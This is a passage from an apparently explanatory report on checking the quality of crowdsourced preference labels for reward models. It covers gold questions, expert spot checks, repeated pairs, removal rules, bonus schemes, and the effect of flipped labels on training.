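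This matters a lot if the buyer wants to use the new labels to improve on an old reward model. Suppose the old model is almost certain that the 356-word answer about necklaces beats the 53-word one. An annotator who prefers the short answer will fail the gold question, and one who shares the old model's bias toward length will pass. Experts who review the questions first will remove some such questions, but probably not the ones that reflect a bias they share.

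Identifying a careless annotator with gold questions also takes time. If careful annotators get 95% of gold questions right, the buyer needs about 25 to recognise somebody who guesses on half of all pairs, with a 5% chance of missing that person and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a careful annotator. If one pair in ten is a gold question, the annotator has to label about 250 pairs to answer that many. The median annotator in Community Alignment did 67 comparisons in total, which would have included about seven gold questions at that rate.

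Meta describes using its attention tests only in the training phase. Evidence from another kind of labelling suggests that limiting tests to training is a mistake. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) studied workers who labelled objects in images, and used gold questions that gave them feedback. Testing workers at the start and then regularly during the work maintained quality significantly better than doing either alone. The same may hold for preference labels, where workers can reduce their effort at least as easily.

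### Re-labelling by experts

The buyer can instead have its own staff judge a sample of the pairs that crowdworkers have already labelled. The Safe RLHF project, which trained a chatbot in 2023 to be helpful and harmless, based its quality control on such checks. Its 70 annotators, from a local labelling firm, sorted responses into 14 categories of harm and ranked them for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

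After an annotator completed a batch, the firm's quality team reviewed it against the researchers' standards, and the researchers then checked a sample of at least 10% themselves. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection. The quality team also collected questions about unclear cases and took them to the researchers, daily during some stages of the project.

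A 90% threshold is far above the agreement rates of 63% to 77% that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for preference labels. This is probably partly because harm categories come with definitions, since Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines raise agreement. Frequent meetings would also help. The agreement rate also depends on how the reviewers work. A reviewer who sees the annotator's label and decides whether it is acceptable will overrule fewer labels than one who judges the pair first and compares afterwards, because nearly any label looks acceptable when the choice is close. A buyer can make the agreement rate more meaningful by hiding the annotator's label until the reviewer has chosen.

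How much a 10% sample reveals depends on the size of the batch:

| True agreement with the researchers | Batch of 100, sample of 10 | Batch of 1,000, sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | passes 91% of the time | passes 99% of the time |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 85% | 54% | 10% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |

With small batches, the threshold rejects a fair number of good batches and accepts many bad ones. It works much better with large batches, but then an annotator may produce a thousand bad labels before anyone notices.

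The Safe RLHF researchers didn't require complete agreement because they considered it unrealistic and too expensive, and because it could introduce their own biases into the data. A 90% threshold carries a smaller risk of the same bias, since annotators who want their batches accepted will learn what the researchers prefer. This bias does the most harm when the labels are meant to show what the public thinks.

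Expert checks have one advantage over gold questions. The buyer can draw the sample after the work has come in, so annotators cannot recognise the test items and save their effort for them.

The main problem is that spot checks take too much of the experts' time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues consider an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week. On datasets with many close calls, experts would have to inspect a few hundred pairs per annotator each week. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

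### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators' labels against their own earlier labels. The buyer repeats a random sample of the pairs in an annotator's workload and counts how often the two labels match. Surveys have long used the same method.

The calculation builds on the attention rate $\eta$, the share of pairs that an annotator judges with care. For pairs judged with care, let the chance of a matching second label be $1-\delta/2$. The number $\delta$ describes how changeable careful judgements are. It is 0 for someone who always makes the same choice again and 1 for someone whose second choice is unrelated to the first. For the remaining pairs, the labels match half the time. Together this gives

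$$P(\text{same label}) = \eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If $A$ is the share of matching labels, the estimated attention rate is $(2A-1)/(1-\delta)$. An annotator who gives the same label 80% of the time has an estimated attention rate of 0.6 if $\delta$ is 0, and 0.86 if $\delta$ is 0.3. The buyer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of $\delta$, which it could get by running the repeat test on people it knows to be careful.

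The main advantage of showing annotators the same comparison twice is that it doesn't penalize unusual tastes. An annotator who sincerely prefers refusals will disagree with most colleagues on borderline requests, but will choose the refusal both times. The method also doesn't need experts or a right answer, although the buyer has to pay for labels it already has.

The number of repeats depends heavily on $\delta$. These are rough figures for telling a fully careful annotator from a less careful one, with a 5% chance of error in each direction:

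| Changeability $\delta$ | Careful people repeat their label | Repeats needed if the other person guesses on half the pairs | Repeats needed if the other person guesses on a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 24 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 60 | 330 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 310 | 1,900 |

The last row matches the ten people who repeated their comparisons of personalised responses after three days. If they had all been fully careful, $\delta$ would have been 0.64, but it was probably lower because some of the inconsistency may have been carelessness. Still, a $\delta$ near zero, which Liu and colleagues call the ideal case, looks optimistic for a repeat after several days.

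They also work out when repeated pairs are better than expert checks. Averaged over all pairs, the earlier formula for agreement with an expert becomes $\frac12 + \eta\bar c/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average of

$$4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

with $p$ for the population and $p_e$ for the expert. This has the same form as the repeat formula, with $\bar c$ in place of $1-\delta$, and the check with the larger number tells the buyer more per pair. So repeating pairs is better when $1-\delta$ is greater than $\bar c$.

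For pairs on which both the population and the expert lean 73 to 27, $\bar c$ is 0.21, and repeated pairs do better as long as $\delta$ is below 0.79, which includes even the changeable people in the last row. For pairs with a 95-to-5 split, $\bar c$ is 0.81, and repeated pairs do better only if $\delta$ is below 0.19. The expert can also be better than an ordinary careful person. An expert who always picks the more popular response raises $\bar c$ on the 73-to-27 pairs to 0.46, so repeated pairs do worse when $\delta$ is 0.64. On real datasets, Liu and colleagues found that repeating pairs did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where most comparisons were close calls.

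The analysis may slightly overrate the method because it uses the same $\delta$ for every pair. The ten people were less consistent when their first preference had been slight, so an annotator who happens to get many close pairs will look less consistent than one who gets clear ones.

The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful with a pair the first time will be careful the second time. If attention varies independently between the two readings, the labels are informative only when the annotator is careful both times, so $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$. An annotator who pays attention to 80% of pairs would then get an estimate of 0.64, and a buyer who didn't know this could mistake a fairly careful annotator for a poor one.

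If a repeated pair appears too soon, annotators may recognise it and repeat their earlier answer without reading. A longer wait makes this less likely but gives careful annotators more time to change their minds.

The most important limit of repeating pairs is that it doesn't catch consistent bias. Someone who always picks the longer response will do so both times and get a perfect score, as will someone who has misread the guidelines or who consistently lies about which product recommendation is better. An annotator who always clicks on the left will also get a perfect score if the software shows the responses in the same order twice. This last problem is easy to fix by having the software swap the responses the second time, so that this annotator contradicts themselves on every pair.

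### Speed and clicking patterns

Buyers can also look for carelessness in data that the labelling software records anyway. The two answers about necklaces total 409 words. At 250 words a minute, reading both takes more than a minute and a half, so an annotator who chooses after eight seconds can't have read them in full.

A label made in eight seconds may still be good if the first sentence of one response shows that it answers the wrong question. Spending a long time on a pair doesn't prove that someone was reading, because they may have left the page open and done something else. Speed is therefore more useful for deciding whose work to inspect, based on an average over many pairs, than for judging a single label.

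Always choosing one side is clearer evidence, provided that the software shuffles the responses. A careful annotator has about a one in a million chance of picking the left-hand response 20 times in a row. Weaker patterns are less reliable evidence, because about 6% of careful annotators will pick one side at least 60 times in 100 by luck alone. In a workforce as large as Community Alignment's, a buyer who treated 60 out of 100 as suspicious would flag roughly 200 careful annotators.

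Checking whether a worker favors the left or right response catches only the laziest cheating, because anyone who knows about the check can click left and right at random. The software can also record other patterns, such as how often someone picks the longer response, but it's hard to tell whether these reflect a habit or a preference.

### Recognising the test items

Annotators have good reason to work out which items are tests, especially if their pay depends on the results. Gold questions are vulnerable because a buyer has a limited number of them and shows the same ones to many people. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, used data from a real platform to show that workers who pool information can identify the gold questions, even when the buyer randomises the questions or generates them by program.

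In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco and colleagues tested what happened when workers knew which questions were gold. The workers spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work went up. They may not have been trying to cheat, though. Someone who wants to do as little as possible could use the same information to answer only the gold questions carefully.

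A larger and fresher supply of gold questions makes them harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred. If a reward model chooses them, new ones cost almost nothing. Annotators can less easily work together to spot repeated pairs, because each annotator gets different ones and would have to rely on their own memory or notes.

### Annotators who use chatbots

None of these checks was designed to catch an annotator who gives the task to a chatbot. Most of what researchers know about this practice comes from tasks where people write text. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The true share is probably higher, since researchers with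 more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing reported this more often (60%), and others may not have looked. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one who studied diverging preferences), in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

The 44 researchers mostly relied on their own judgement to spot AI use. Nearly two thirds mentioned a writing style typical of AI, and as many mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five had used automatic detectors, which become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text. Nine had heard about the AI use from the workers themselves. The most common precautions were warnings and attention tests, and about a third of the researchers who took precautions had disabled copying and pasting. But AI-written answers can pass standard quality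 checks, according to 2025 research by Westwood that the survey cites. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

A preference label is even harder to check than a paragraph, because a click has no writing style. If the buyer asks workers to explain their choices, there is some text to examine, and Community Alignment's auditors removed people they suspected of using AI tools. But 72% of annotations in the main phase came without reasons, so the auditors could examine only the choice itself.

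An annotator who copies a chatbot's choices would also do well on most spot checks. A modern chatbot can tell an essay from a recipe, and it would probably agree with a reward model on the pairs that are easiest for the reward model and make much the same choice when shown a pair again. The buyer would then be paying human rates for labels it could have generated itself at a fraction of the price.

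Secret chatbot use also does harm besides wasting money when a project is collecting the views of different people. In the survey that led to the Community Alignment dataset, Meta's researchers found that the English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of participants. If chatbots favor the same values when they choose between responses, workers who secretly use them would remove the variety that the dataset was meant to capture.

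Blocking copying and pasting does less to prevent careless work than to prevent chatbot use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 US crowdworkers classify texts. The study disabled copying and pasting, used several checks for bots and poor data, and gave each person only 20 texts to avoid fatigue. The crowdworkers still consistently agreed less with the other human coders than language models did. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93.

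In projects like these, a crowdworker who secretly used a language model might have looked better than one who did the work themselves. A buyer who sees agreement rates and gold-question scores rise during a project should therefore consider whether the annotators have improved or have started using chatbots.

Contested pairs, which reveal little about carelessness, might help detect annotators who use a chatbot. A buyer could have a popular chatbot label 20 pairs on which careful people split 73 to 27, and look for annotators who match it on every pair. If the chatbot always sides with the majority, a careful person has about a 0.2% chance of matching it on all 20. Among 3,603 careful annotators, about seven would still match, so a match would justify a closer look but not removal. The method would also miss anyone who used a chatbot that chooses differently or who changed a few of the chatbot's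 answers.

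## Rules for removing annotators and the mistakes they make

Even careful people fail some checks, so a buyer needs a rule for how much evidence justifies removing someone. For its Community Alignment dataset, Meta removed people who failed two attention tests during training, and later those who wrote two or more poor explanations or submitted copied or suspected AI-written ones. Meta mainly tried to improve quality by giving annotators extra guidance, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that it removed more than 350 people, all of whom had failed several checks. That is roughly 9 to 10% of the workforce, depending on whether the dataset's 3,603 annotators include the people removed.

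A buyer can remove annotators after a fixed number of failures, such as two failed tests or two poor explanations, or set a maximum failure rate, such as 15% of all tests. It can also run a statistical test of whether a careless person would be much more likely than a careful one to produce a given record. If many annotators have labelled the same pairs, the buyer can set a minimum reliability score, such as one from Dawid and Skene's method.

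Some cases need a human reviewer, such as those that depend on whether an explanation looks AI-written. A reviewer can also find innocent reasons for a bad record. At Meta, for example, many annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling software that they needed help over live video calls. A rule based on speed or unfinished work might have removed them for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

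### Two failures

Suppose an annotator fails each attention test with probability $f$, independently of the others. After $n$ tests, the chance of at least two failures is

$$P(\text{removed}) = 1-(1-f)^n-nf(1-f)^{n-1}$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of failing no tests and of failing exactly one. A careful annotator might fail 3% of tests because of misclicks or badly written items. Someone who clicks at random on every test fails 75% of them, and someone who clicks at random on half fails 37.5%.

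| Tests taken | Careful annotator | Random on half the tests | Random on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 14% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 62% | 98% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rule works well for between five and ten tests. After that, it catches few more careless annotators and removes more and more careful ones. If one pair in ten is a test, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week will take 100 tests in the first week, and by the end of that week the rule will have removed four out of five careful annotators.

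Trainees in Community Alignment's training phase saw so few attention tests that, if the software had assigned the tests at random, the rule would have caught only about 15% of people who clicked at random throughout.

The rule about poor explanations could have been much harsher on the busiest annotators. Suppose auditors rate 2% of a careful annotator's explanations as poor. The median annotator explained about 19 comparisons. If auditors read all 19, a careful annotator would have about a 5% chance of at least two poor ratings. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations, which probably meant around 180 explanations. If auditors read all of those, the chance would be 88%. The real risks were lower because auditors read only a sample, but the busiest annotators would still have faced the greatest risk.

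### Rules for long-serving annotators

A maximum failure rate avoids penalizing annotators who stay longer and so take more tests. Suppose the buyer removes anyone who fails more than 15% of a block of 20 tests, meaning four or more. In each block, a careful annotator has a 0.3% chance of removal, and someone who clicks at random on half the tests has a 97% chance. If the buyer restarts the count after every block, a careful annotator who takes 100 tests has a 1.3% chance of removal, compared with 81% under the two-failure rule.

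The buyer has to wait for enough tests before removing anyone. After five tests, a single failure is a 20% failure rate, so a limit of 15% would remove 14% of careful annotators. A rate based on the annotator's whole history reacts slowly to a change in behavior. If someone who has failed 15 of 500 tests starts clicking at random, the overall rate would take about 100 more tests to exceed 15%. At one test in ten pairs, that would allow about 1,000 random labels. Starting a new count every 20 tests avoids this delay.

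A sequential test updates the evidence after every result, so the buyer can act before a block ends. Statisticians developed such tests for factory inspection. The buyer keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the annotator's record if they click at random on half the tests, divided by its probability if they are careful. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.375/0.03, or 12.5, and a pass multiplies it by 0.625/0.97, or 0.64. Six passes therefore slightly more than cancel one failure.

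Suppose the buyer removes annotators when the ratio reaches 1,000, and never lets it fall below 1, so that a long good record doesn't protect someone who stops trying. If an annotator with a ratio of 1 fails three tests in a row, the ratio rises to 1,953 and the buyer removes them. If they instead pass 20 tests between two failures, the ratio never exceeds 12.5. Someone who clicks at random on half the tests lasts about a dozen tests on average, and someone who does so on every test lasts four or five. A careful annotator has less than a 4% chance of removal over 100 tests.

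All these figures assume that failures are independent. If a translator makes one test nonsensical, hundreds of people will fail it for the same reason. A buyer can check whether failures are concentrated on particular tests before counting them against anyone.

In an example from Liu and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs*, a company expects annotators to judge 95% of pairs with care and penalises anyone who falls to 80% or below. Its statistical test has to distinguish these two levels, and anyone in between could pass or fail. If careful people repeat their own label 95% of the time, the company would need about 220 repeated pairs per annotator to keep the chance of error at 5% in each direction. The cutoff would be close to 90% matching labels.

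The screening test assumes that an annotator is careless until the evidence shows otherwise. This assumption doesn't matter much when the buyer tries to limit both kinds of error, keeping careless annotators and removing careful ones, as the test is designed to do. But a buyer that worried only about keeping careless annotators would fail anyone with too few checks, since a short record can't prove that someone is careful. Assuming that annotators are careful would protect newcomers but let careless ones stay longer.

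### How many of those removed are careful

A rule with low error rates can still remove many careful people if most of the workforce is careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators are careless, and a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the careful ones. It flags about 48 people from each group. If 200 of the 1,000 were careless, the same test would flag 190 careless people and 40 careful ones.

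The buyer can reduce these mistakes by giving everyone it flags a second test. In the first example, a second test with the same error rates would flag about 45 careless people and only two or three careful ones. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. An annotator with unusual tastes who fails one comparison with colleagues will probably fail the next one too, so the second test should measure something else, such as how often the annotator makes the same choice when shown the same item again.

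Removing a fixed share of annotators with the lowest reliability scores is riskier because it removes the same number however good the workforce is. If all annotators are equally careful, their ranking is pure luck, and each would have a 28% chance of remaining after twelve monthly cuts of 10%. The buyer might still think the policy was working, because people with low scores would leave every month.

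### A filter that kept 29 of 60 people

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows how a strict filter can make results look better. In the main experiment, crowdworkers judged which of several systems wrote better stories. In a second experiment, 60 workers on Mechanical Turk compared two sets of images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One set came from ordinary prompts and the other from prompts with scrambled word order, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". The images from the ordinary prompts should have been better.

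Each worker made four such comparisons, based on one, two, four and eight images from each side. For each comparison, they estimated the chance that the first system was better and, separately, the chance that the second was better. The two answers should add up to 100%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky removed anyone whose answers added up to more than 110% on any comparison. They also removed non-native English speakers and anyone who had submitted the task more than once, leaving only 29 people.

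The preference for the ordinary prompts was stronger among these 29, who were more certain of their answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend the filter partly for this reason and partly because, after filtering, it made less difference which way round they asked the question. But the average preferences all pointed in the expected direction even before they removed anyone.

A larger effect doesn't prove that the remaining answers are better, because the filter can enlarge an effect by itself. Suppose one worker gives the ordinary prompts an 80% chance of being better and the scrambled ones 20%, while another answers 80% and 60%. The filter removes the second worker. The average answer for the scrambled prompts then falls from 40% to 20%, which looks like a much stronger preference for the ordinary ones, although no one's answers have changed. The filter also works in only one direction,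 so a worker who answers 30% and 20% stays despite being just as inconsistent.

The filter may also have removed many people who answered honestly. Suppose a worker knows roughly what they think, but each estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Their estimates would add up to more than 110% on about 16% of comparisons, and with four chances to fail, they would have a 49% chance of being removed. The filter could therefore have removed about half the group even if every worker was paying attention, though this doesn't show that the 31 people removed were like the worker in this example.

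In this study, the researchers knew which images ought to win, so a stronger preference for them is some evidence that the filter works. Preference labels usually have no known correct answer. If 73% of annotators prefer one response and the buyer removes everyone else, the preference rises to 100%, whether or not the people removed had judged carefully. A fairer test would be whether the filter also improves accuracy on separate questions with known answers.

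### Retraining annotators or giving their labels less weight

Retraining suits annotators who have misread the guidelines, so Meta's emphasis on guidance makes sense for a project with English instructions and workers in five countries.

Retraining can look more effective than it is. A careful annotator who usually fails 3% of tests might fail two out of 20 by bad luck. If a supervisor then goes through the guidelines with them, their failure rate will probably drop from 10% to about 3%, as it would have without the conversation. To find out whether retraining works, the buyer could retrain a random half of the people it flags and compare their later failure rate with that of the other half.

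The buyer can also keep a careless annotator but give their labels less weight. Under the coin-flip model, an annotator with attention rate $\eta$ provides about $\eta^2$ times as much information per label on close pairs as a careful one, so someone who guesses half the time provides about a quarter as much. The best estimate of the population's preference weights each label by $\eta$.

The table shows what this does when three careful annotators and a less careful one label the same close pair. Each number is an equivalent number of careful labels.

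| Attention rate of the fourth annotator | Count all votes equally | Remove the fourth annotator | Count the fourth vote as $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.61 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the fourth annotator helps only if they guess on more than about half the pairs and the buyer would otherwise count their votes in full. Liu and colleagues' example company penalizes annotators below the 80% level, which is well above that point, so labels from someone just below it are still worth having. They are poor value, though, because the buyer pays for a full label and gets about 0.64 of one. Replacing the annotator makes sense if a more careful one is available and doesn't cost too much to hire and train.

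The buyer can change an annotator's weight later, whereas an annotator who has been removed may not come back. But weighting depends on a good estimate of $\eta$, which is hardest to get for newcomers. It also gives annotators no reason to improve unless somebody tells them about the problem or changes their pay.

### Labels already collected

After removing an annotator, the buyer has to decide what to do with that person's earlier labels. Discarding them all can waste a lot of good work. Suppose 1,000 annotators have each labelled 200 pairs and taken 20 attention tests. Of these annotators, 900 are careful and 100 guess on half the pairs. The two-failure rule removes about 108 of the careful annotators and nearly all the careless ones.

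Together, these annotators have supplied about 41,600 labels. Only the careless ones guessed, on about 10,000 pairs. Roughly half of those guesses match the label they would have given with care, which leaves about 5,000 reversed labels. If the buyer discarded everything, it would lose more than 36,000 good labels along with the reversed ones. With the rule of four failures in 20 tests, it would discard about 20,000 labels and still remove almost all the reversed ones.

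A buyer with dated test results can discard labels more selectively. If an annotator passed nearly every test for a month and then began to fail, the earlier labels are probably sound, and the buyer needs to discard only the later ones. If an annotator has admitted to using a chatbot from the start, the case for discarding everything is stronger. In doubtful cases, the buyer can send a sample of the pairs to other annotators before deciding, or give the labels less weight.

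In its account of the quality checks, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* doesn't say whether Meta kept the labels of the people it removed. The answer matters to anyone who uses the dataset, because a project can remove 350 people and still keep their labels.

### Bonuses for careful work

A buyer can also use pay to make careful work worthwhile. Liu and colleagues study this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer can't see how hard someone works. The annotator chooses an attention rate $\eta$ and finds each further increase at least as tiring as the last. Their overall satisfaction is

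$$U_a = G(w)-E(\eta)$$

where $w$ is their pay, $G$ is the value they place on it, and $E$ is the effort. The company gains $\mu(\eta)-w$, which is the value of the labels minus the pay.

If the company could see $\eta$, it would pay the annotator just enough to work at the level that suits the company best. In practice it sees only the results of $n$ checks, such as how often the annotator repeats their own labels. Liu and colleagues ask how quickly the company's gain approaches what it would be if the company could see $\eta$, as the number of checks grows.

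They compare two ways of paying. In a pass-or-fail scheme, the annotator gets a fixed bonus if enough checks match. In a linear scheme, every match adds the same amount. The shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \quad\text{for pass-or-fail pay, and}\quad \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{for linear pay.}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 1,000 therefore cuts the shortfall about fourfold with pass-or-fail pay and tenfold with linear pay. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than $1/n$, although another scheme might have a smaller shortfall with the same number of checks.

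Pass-or-fail pay does worse because annotators adapt to the pass mark. Suppose careful people always repeat their labels and the bonus requires a match on 80% of checks. With 100 checks, an annotator whose true match rate is 90% will almost certainly get the bonus, but that rate could fall to 87% and the annotator would still have about a 98% chance. With 1,000 checks, luck matters less, so the rate could fall to 82.5% with the same chance. More checks measure the match rate more precisely, but they also let annotators work closer to the pass mark.

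The company can anticipate this and set the pass mark slightly below the quality it wants. The annotator then works at the right level but may still lose the whole bonus. Most people dislike this risk, so the company must pay more to make the job acceptable. Adding checks reduces the chance of missing the bonus exponentially if the annotator's effort is fixed, but much more slowly if the annotator adapts. Liu and colleagues extend the result to gold questions and a broad class of statistical estimates of care in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

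Linear pay avoids this because more care always raises an annotator's expected pay. Chance still affects pay, but good and bad luck increasingly cancel out as the number of checks grows.

Removing annotators who fall below a cutoff works like a pass-or-fail bonus in which the reward is more work. Annotators who know the cutoff have a reason to stay just above it. They will leave a larger margin if the work pays well, but the buyer still shouldn't expect those who pass to be much better than the rule requires.

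Better checks make both schemes cheaper. If $c$ measures how strongly the chance of passing a check depends on care, each check provides information

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

Suppose an annotator's attention rate is 0.8. Then $c$ is 0.21 for expert checks on pairs where both the population and experts split 73 to 27, and 0.7 for repeated pairs that careful people label the same way 85% of the time. With the same number of checks, using repeated pairs instead of expert checks reduces the shortfall about fifteenfold under linear pay and fourfold under pass-or-fail pay.

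The advantage of linear pay depends on annotators disliking risk and being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. If they can choose between only a few levels of effort, pass-or-fail pay is best, according to 2023 work by Frick and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite. An annotator deciding whether to read the responses or paste them into a chatbot might face such a choice. A pass mark between those two levels of effort would separate them if the checks could tell them apart.

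If annotators don't care about risk, linear pay can reach the ideal even with a single check. But pay has to rise more steeply with the result when the check is less informative. With $c$ at 0.21, it must rise almost five times as steeply as with a perfect check. The formula may then require a negative base payment, which no real employer could use because an unlucky annotator would owe the company money.

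In the model, annotators can raise their measured quality only by taking more care, but real annotators can also use shortcuts. If pay depends on repeating their own labels, they can always choose the longer response. If it depends on agreement with experts, they can guess the experts' tastes. Linear pay could make this problem worse, since every additional match earns money. Combining checks would make such shortcuts harder.

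The evidence for the two payment results comes from mathematical proofs and simulations, not from paying annotators in different ways. The main simulation assumes that careful annotators repeat their own labels 99% of the time, which seems optimistic, although Liu and colleagues report similar patterns with lower consistency. The Prolific experiment in the paper on gold questions doesn't compare payment schemes either, because it offered everyone the same bonus. That paper does cite a 2011 study by Harris in which bonuses based on gold questions improved workers' accuracy, and a scheme by Shah and Zhou that encourages workers to skip questions they are unsure about. For preference labels, a "skip" button would reduce guessing, but the buyer would lose many labels on close pairs.

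### What removal means for the worker

Most of the harm from a wrong removal falls on careful annotators. On crowdwork platforms, they can lose future work and their pay for finished work. The rejections also lower their approval rate, which can make it harder to get work from other buyers.

In their study of stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warned that they would reject the work of anyone who failed attention checks or gave answers "unusually different from other survey respondents". The paper doesn't list unusual answers among its reasons for excluding people, so the warning may have been only a deterrent. But it's odd in a study of people's own preferences, because it gives workers a financial reason to guess what everyone else will say.

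It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a worker deserved to be removed. In the Reddit post that Liu and colleagues quote, the Outlier worker had little sympathy for supposed cheats who complained that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid". The post doesn't show whether those people had all cheated or whether some had merely failed an unreliable test.

There is a good case for requiring stronger evidence to withhold an annotator's pay than to stop sending them work. An annotator who guesses on half the pairs has still read the other half, and a careful annotator who fails two tests out of 20 may have done everything the buyer asked. A buyer can protect its data by giving doubtful labels less weight or discarding them, whether or not it pays for them.

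Letting workers appeal their removal would catch some mistakes, but an appeal is only useful if the buyer tells the worker what they got wrong. If the evidence comes from gold questions, this reveals which items are tests, and the worker can tell others. The buyer could show only the failed items and then stop using them, which would be easy if a reward model can choose replacements. If the buyer instead suspects that AI wrote an explanation, there may be no failed item to show. A short supervised session on new pairs could then be fairer than asking the worker to prove that they wrote the text.

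## How wrong labels affect the reward model

When a buyer removes a careless annotator, that person loses work and the buyer loses some usable labels. Whether the removal is worthwhile depends on how much the careless labels would have harmed training. A large dataset can tolerate many random mistakes. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of response do more harm, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

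### Random mistakes

The flip rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that a label is the reverse of the one the annotator would have given with care. Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer response 1, and every label has the same flip rate. A recorded label favours response 1 either because a careful choice of response 1 survived or because a careful choice of response 2 got flipped:

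$$(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p) = \frac12 + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

This is the coin-flip model of inattention with an attention rate of $1-2\epsilon$, so an annotator who guesses on 20% of pairs has a flip rate of 10%.

As long as the flip rate $\epsilon$ is below ½, the more popular response still gets most of the labels. If 73% of careful people prefer the sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker, a flip rate of 20% lowers its recorded share to 64%. With unlimited labels, a reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly even if 40% of the labels were reversed. At ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the less popular response gets most of them.

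A reward model trained on flipped labels would still get the size of the gaps wrong. The table shows the gap it would learn if it fitted those labels exactly, and how many times as many labels the buyer would need on close comparisons.

| | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.3$ | $\epsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap of 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| True gap of 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
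| True gap of 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Labels needed | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 6.3 times | 25 times |

Wrong labels shrink large score gaps the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, a response that no careful person would choose still wins a fifth of the time, so the gap that best fits the labels for any one pair can't exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. A true gap of six points then looks only 2.4 times as large as a gap of one point. A reward model can't reproduce these numbers exactly, because its scores have to be consistent across pairs. Six steps of one point each would add up to 3.4 at this flip rate, not 1.38, so the learned scores have to be a compromise.

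The last row follows from sampling error. To tell which response is more popular, the buyer has to detect how far the recorded share lies from ½, and flips multiply that distance by $1-2\epsilon$. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. On clear comparisons, flips multiply the number needed by more than this, but it stays small. If 95% of careful people prefer the same response, one careful label identifies it 95% of the time, and the majority of seven labels does about as well at a flip rate of 20%.

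### What the buyer gains by removing random clickers

Suppose 20% of annotators click at random, the rest are always careful, and everyone labels the same number of pairs. The overall flip rate is then 10%. On close comparisons, $N$ of these labels carry as much information as $0.8^2N = 0.64N$ careful ones. If the buyer removes the random clickers, the remaining $0.8N$ careful labels carry 25% more information than the full set did, because random labels no longer dilute them.

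The advantage disappears if the removed people guessed on only half of their pairs, since the full dataset would then be worth $0.81N$.

The benefit of screening also disappears if the rule removes too many careful annotators. If a share $c$ of annotators click at random, a full dataset of $N$ labels is worth $(1-c)^2N$ careful labels. A rule that removes all the random clickers and a share $x$ of the careful annotators leaves $(1-c)(1-x)N$. The two are equal when $x = c$, so screening helps only if $x$ is smaller than $c$. If 20% of annotators click at random, the rule must remove fewer than 20% of the careful ones, and if 5% do, fewer than 5%. The rule that removes anyone who fails two attention tests wrongly removes 12% of careful annotators by their twentieth test, which would improve the dataset in the first case and make it worse in the second.

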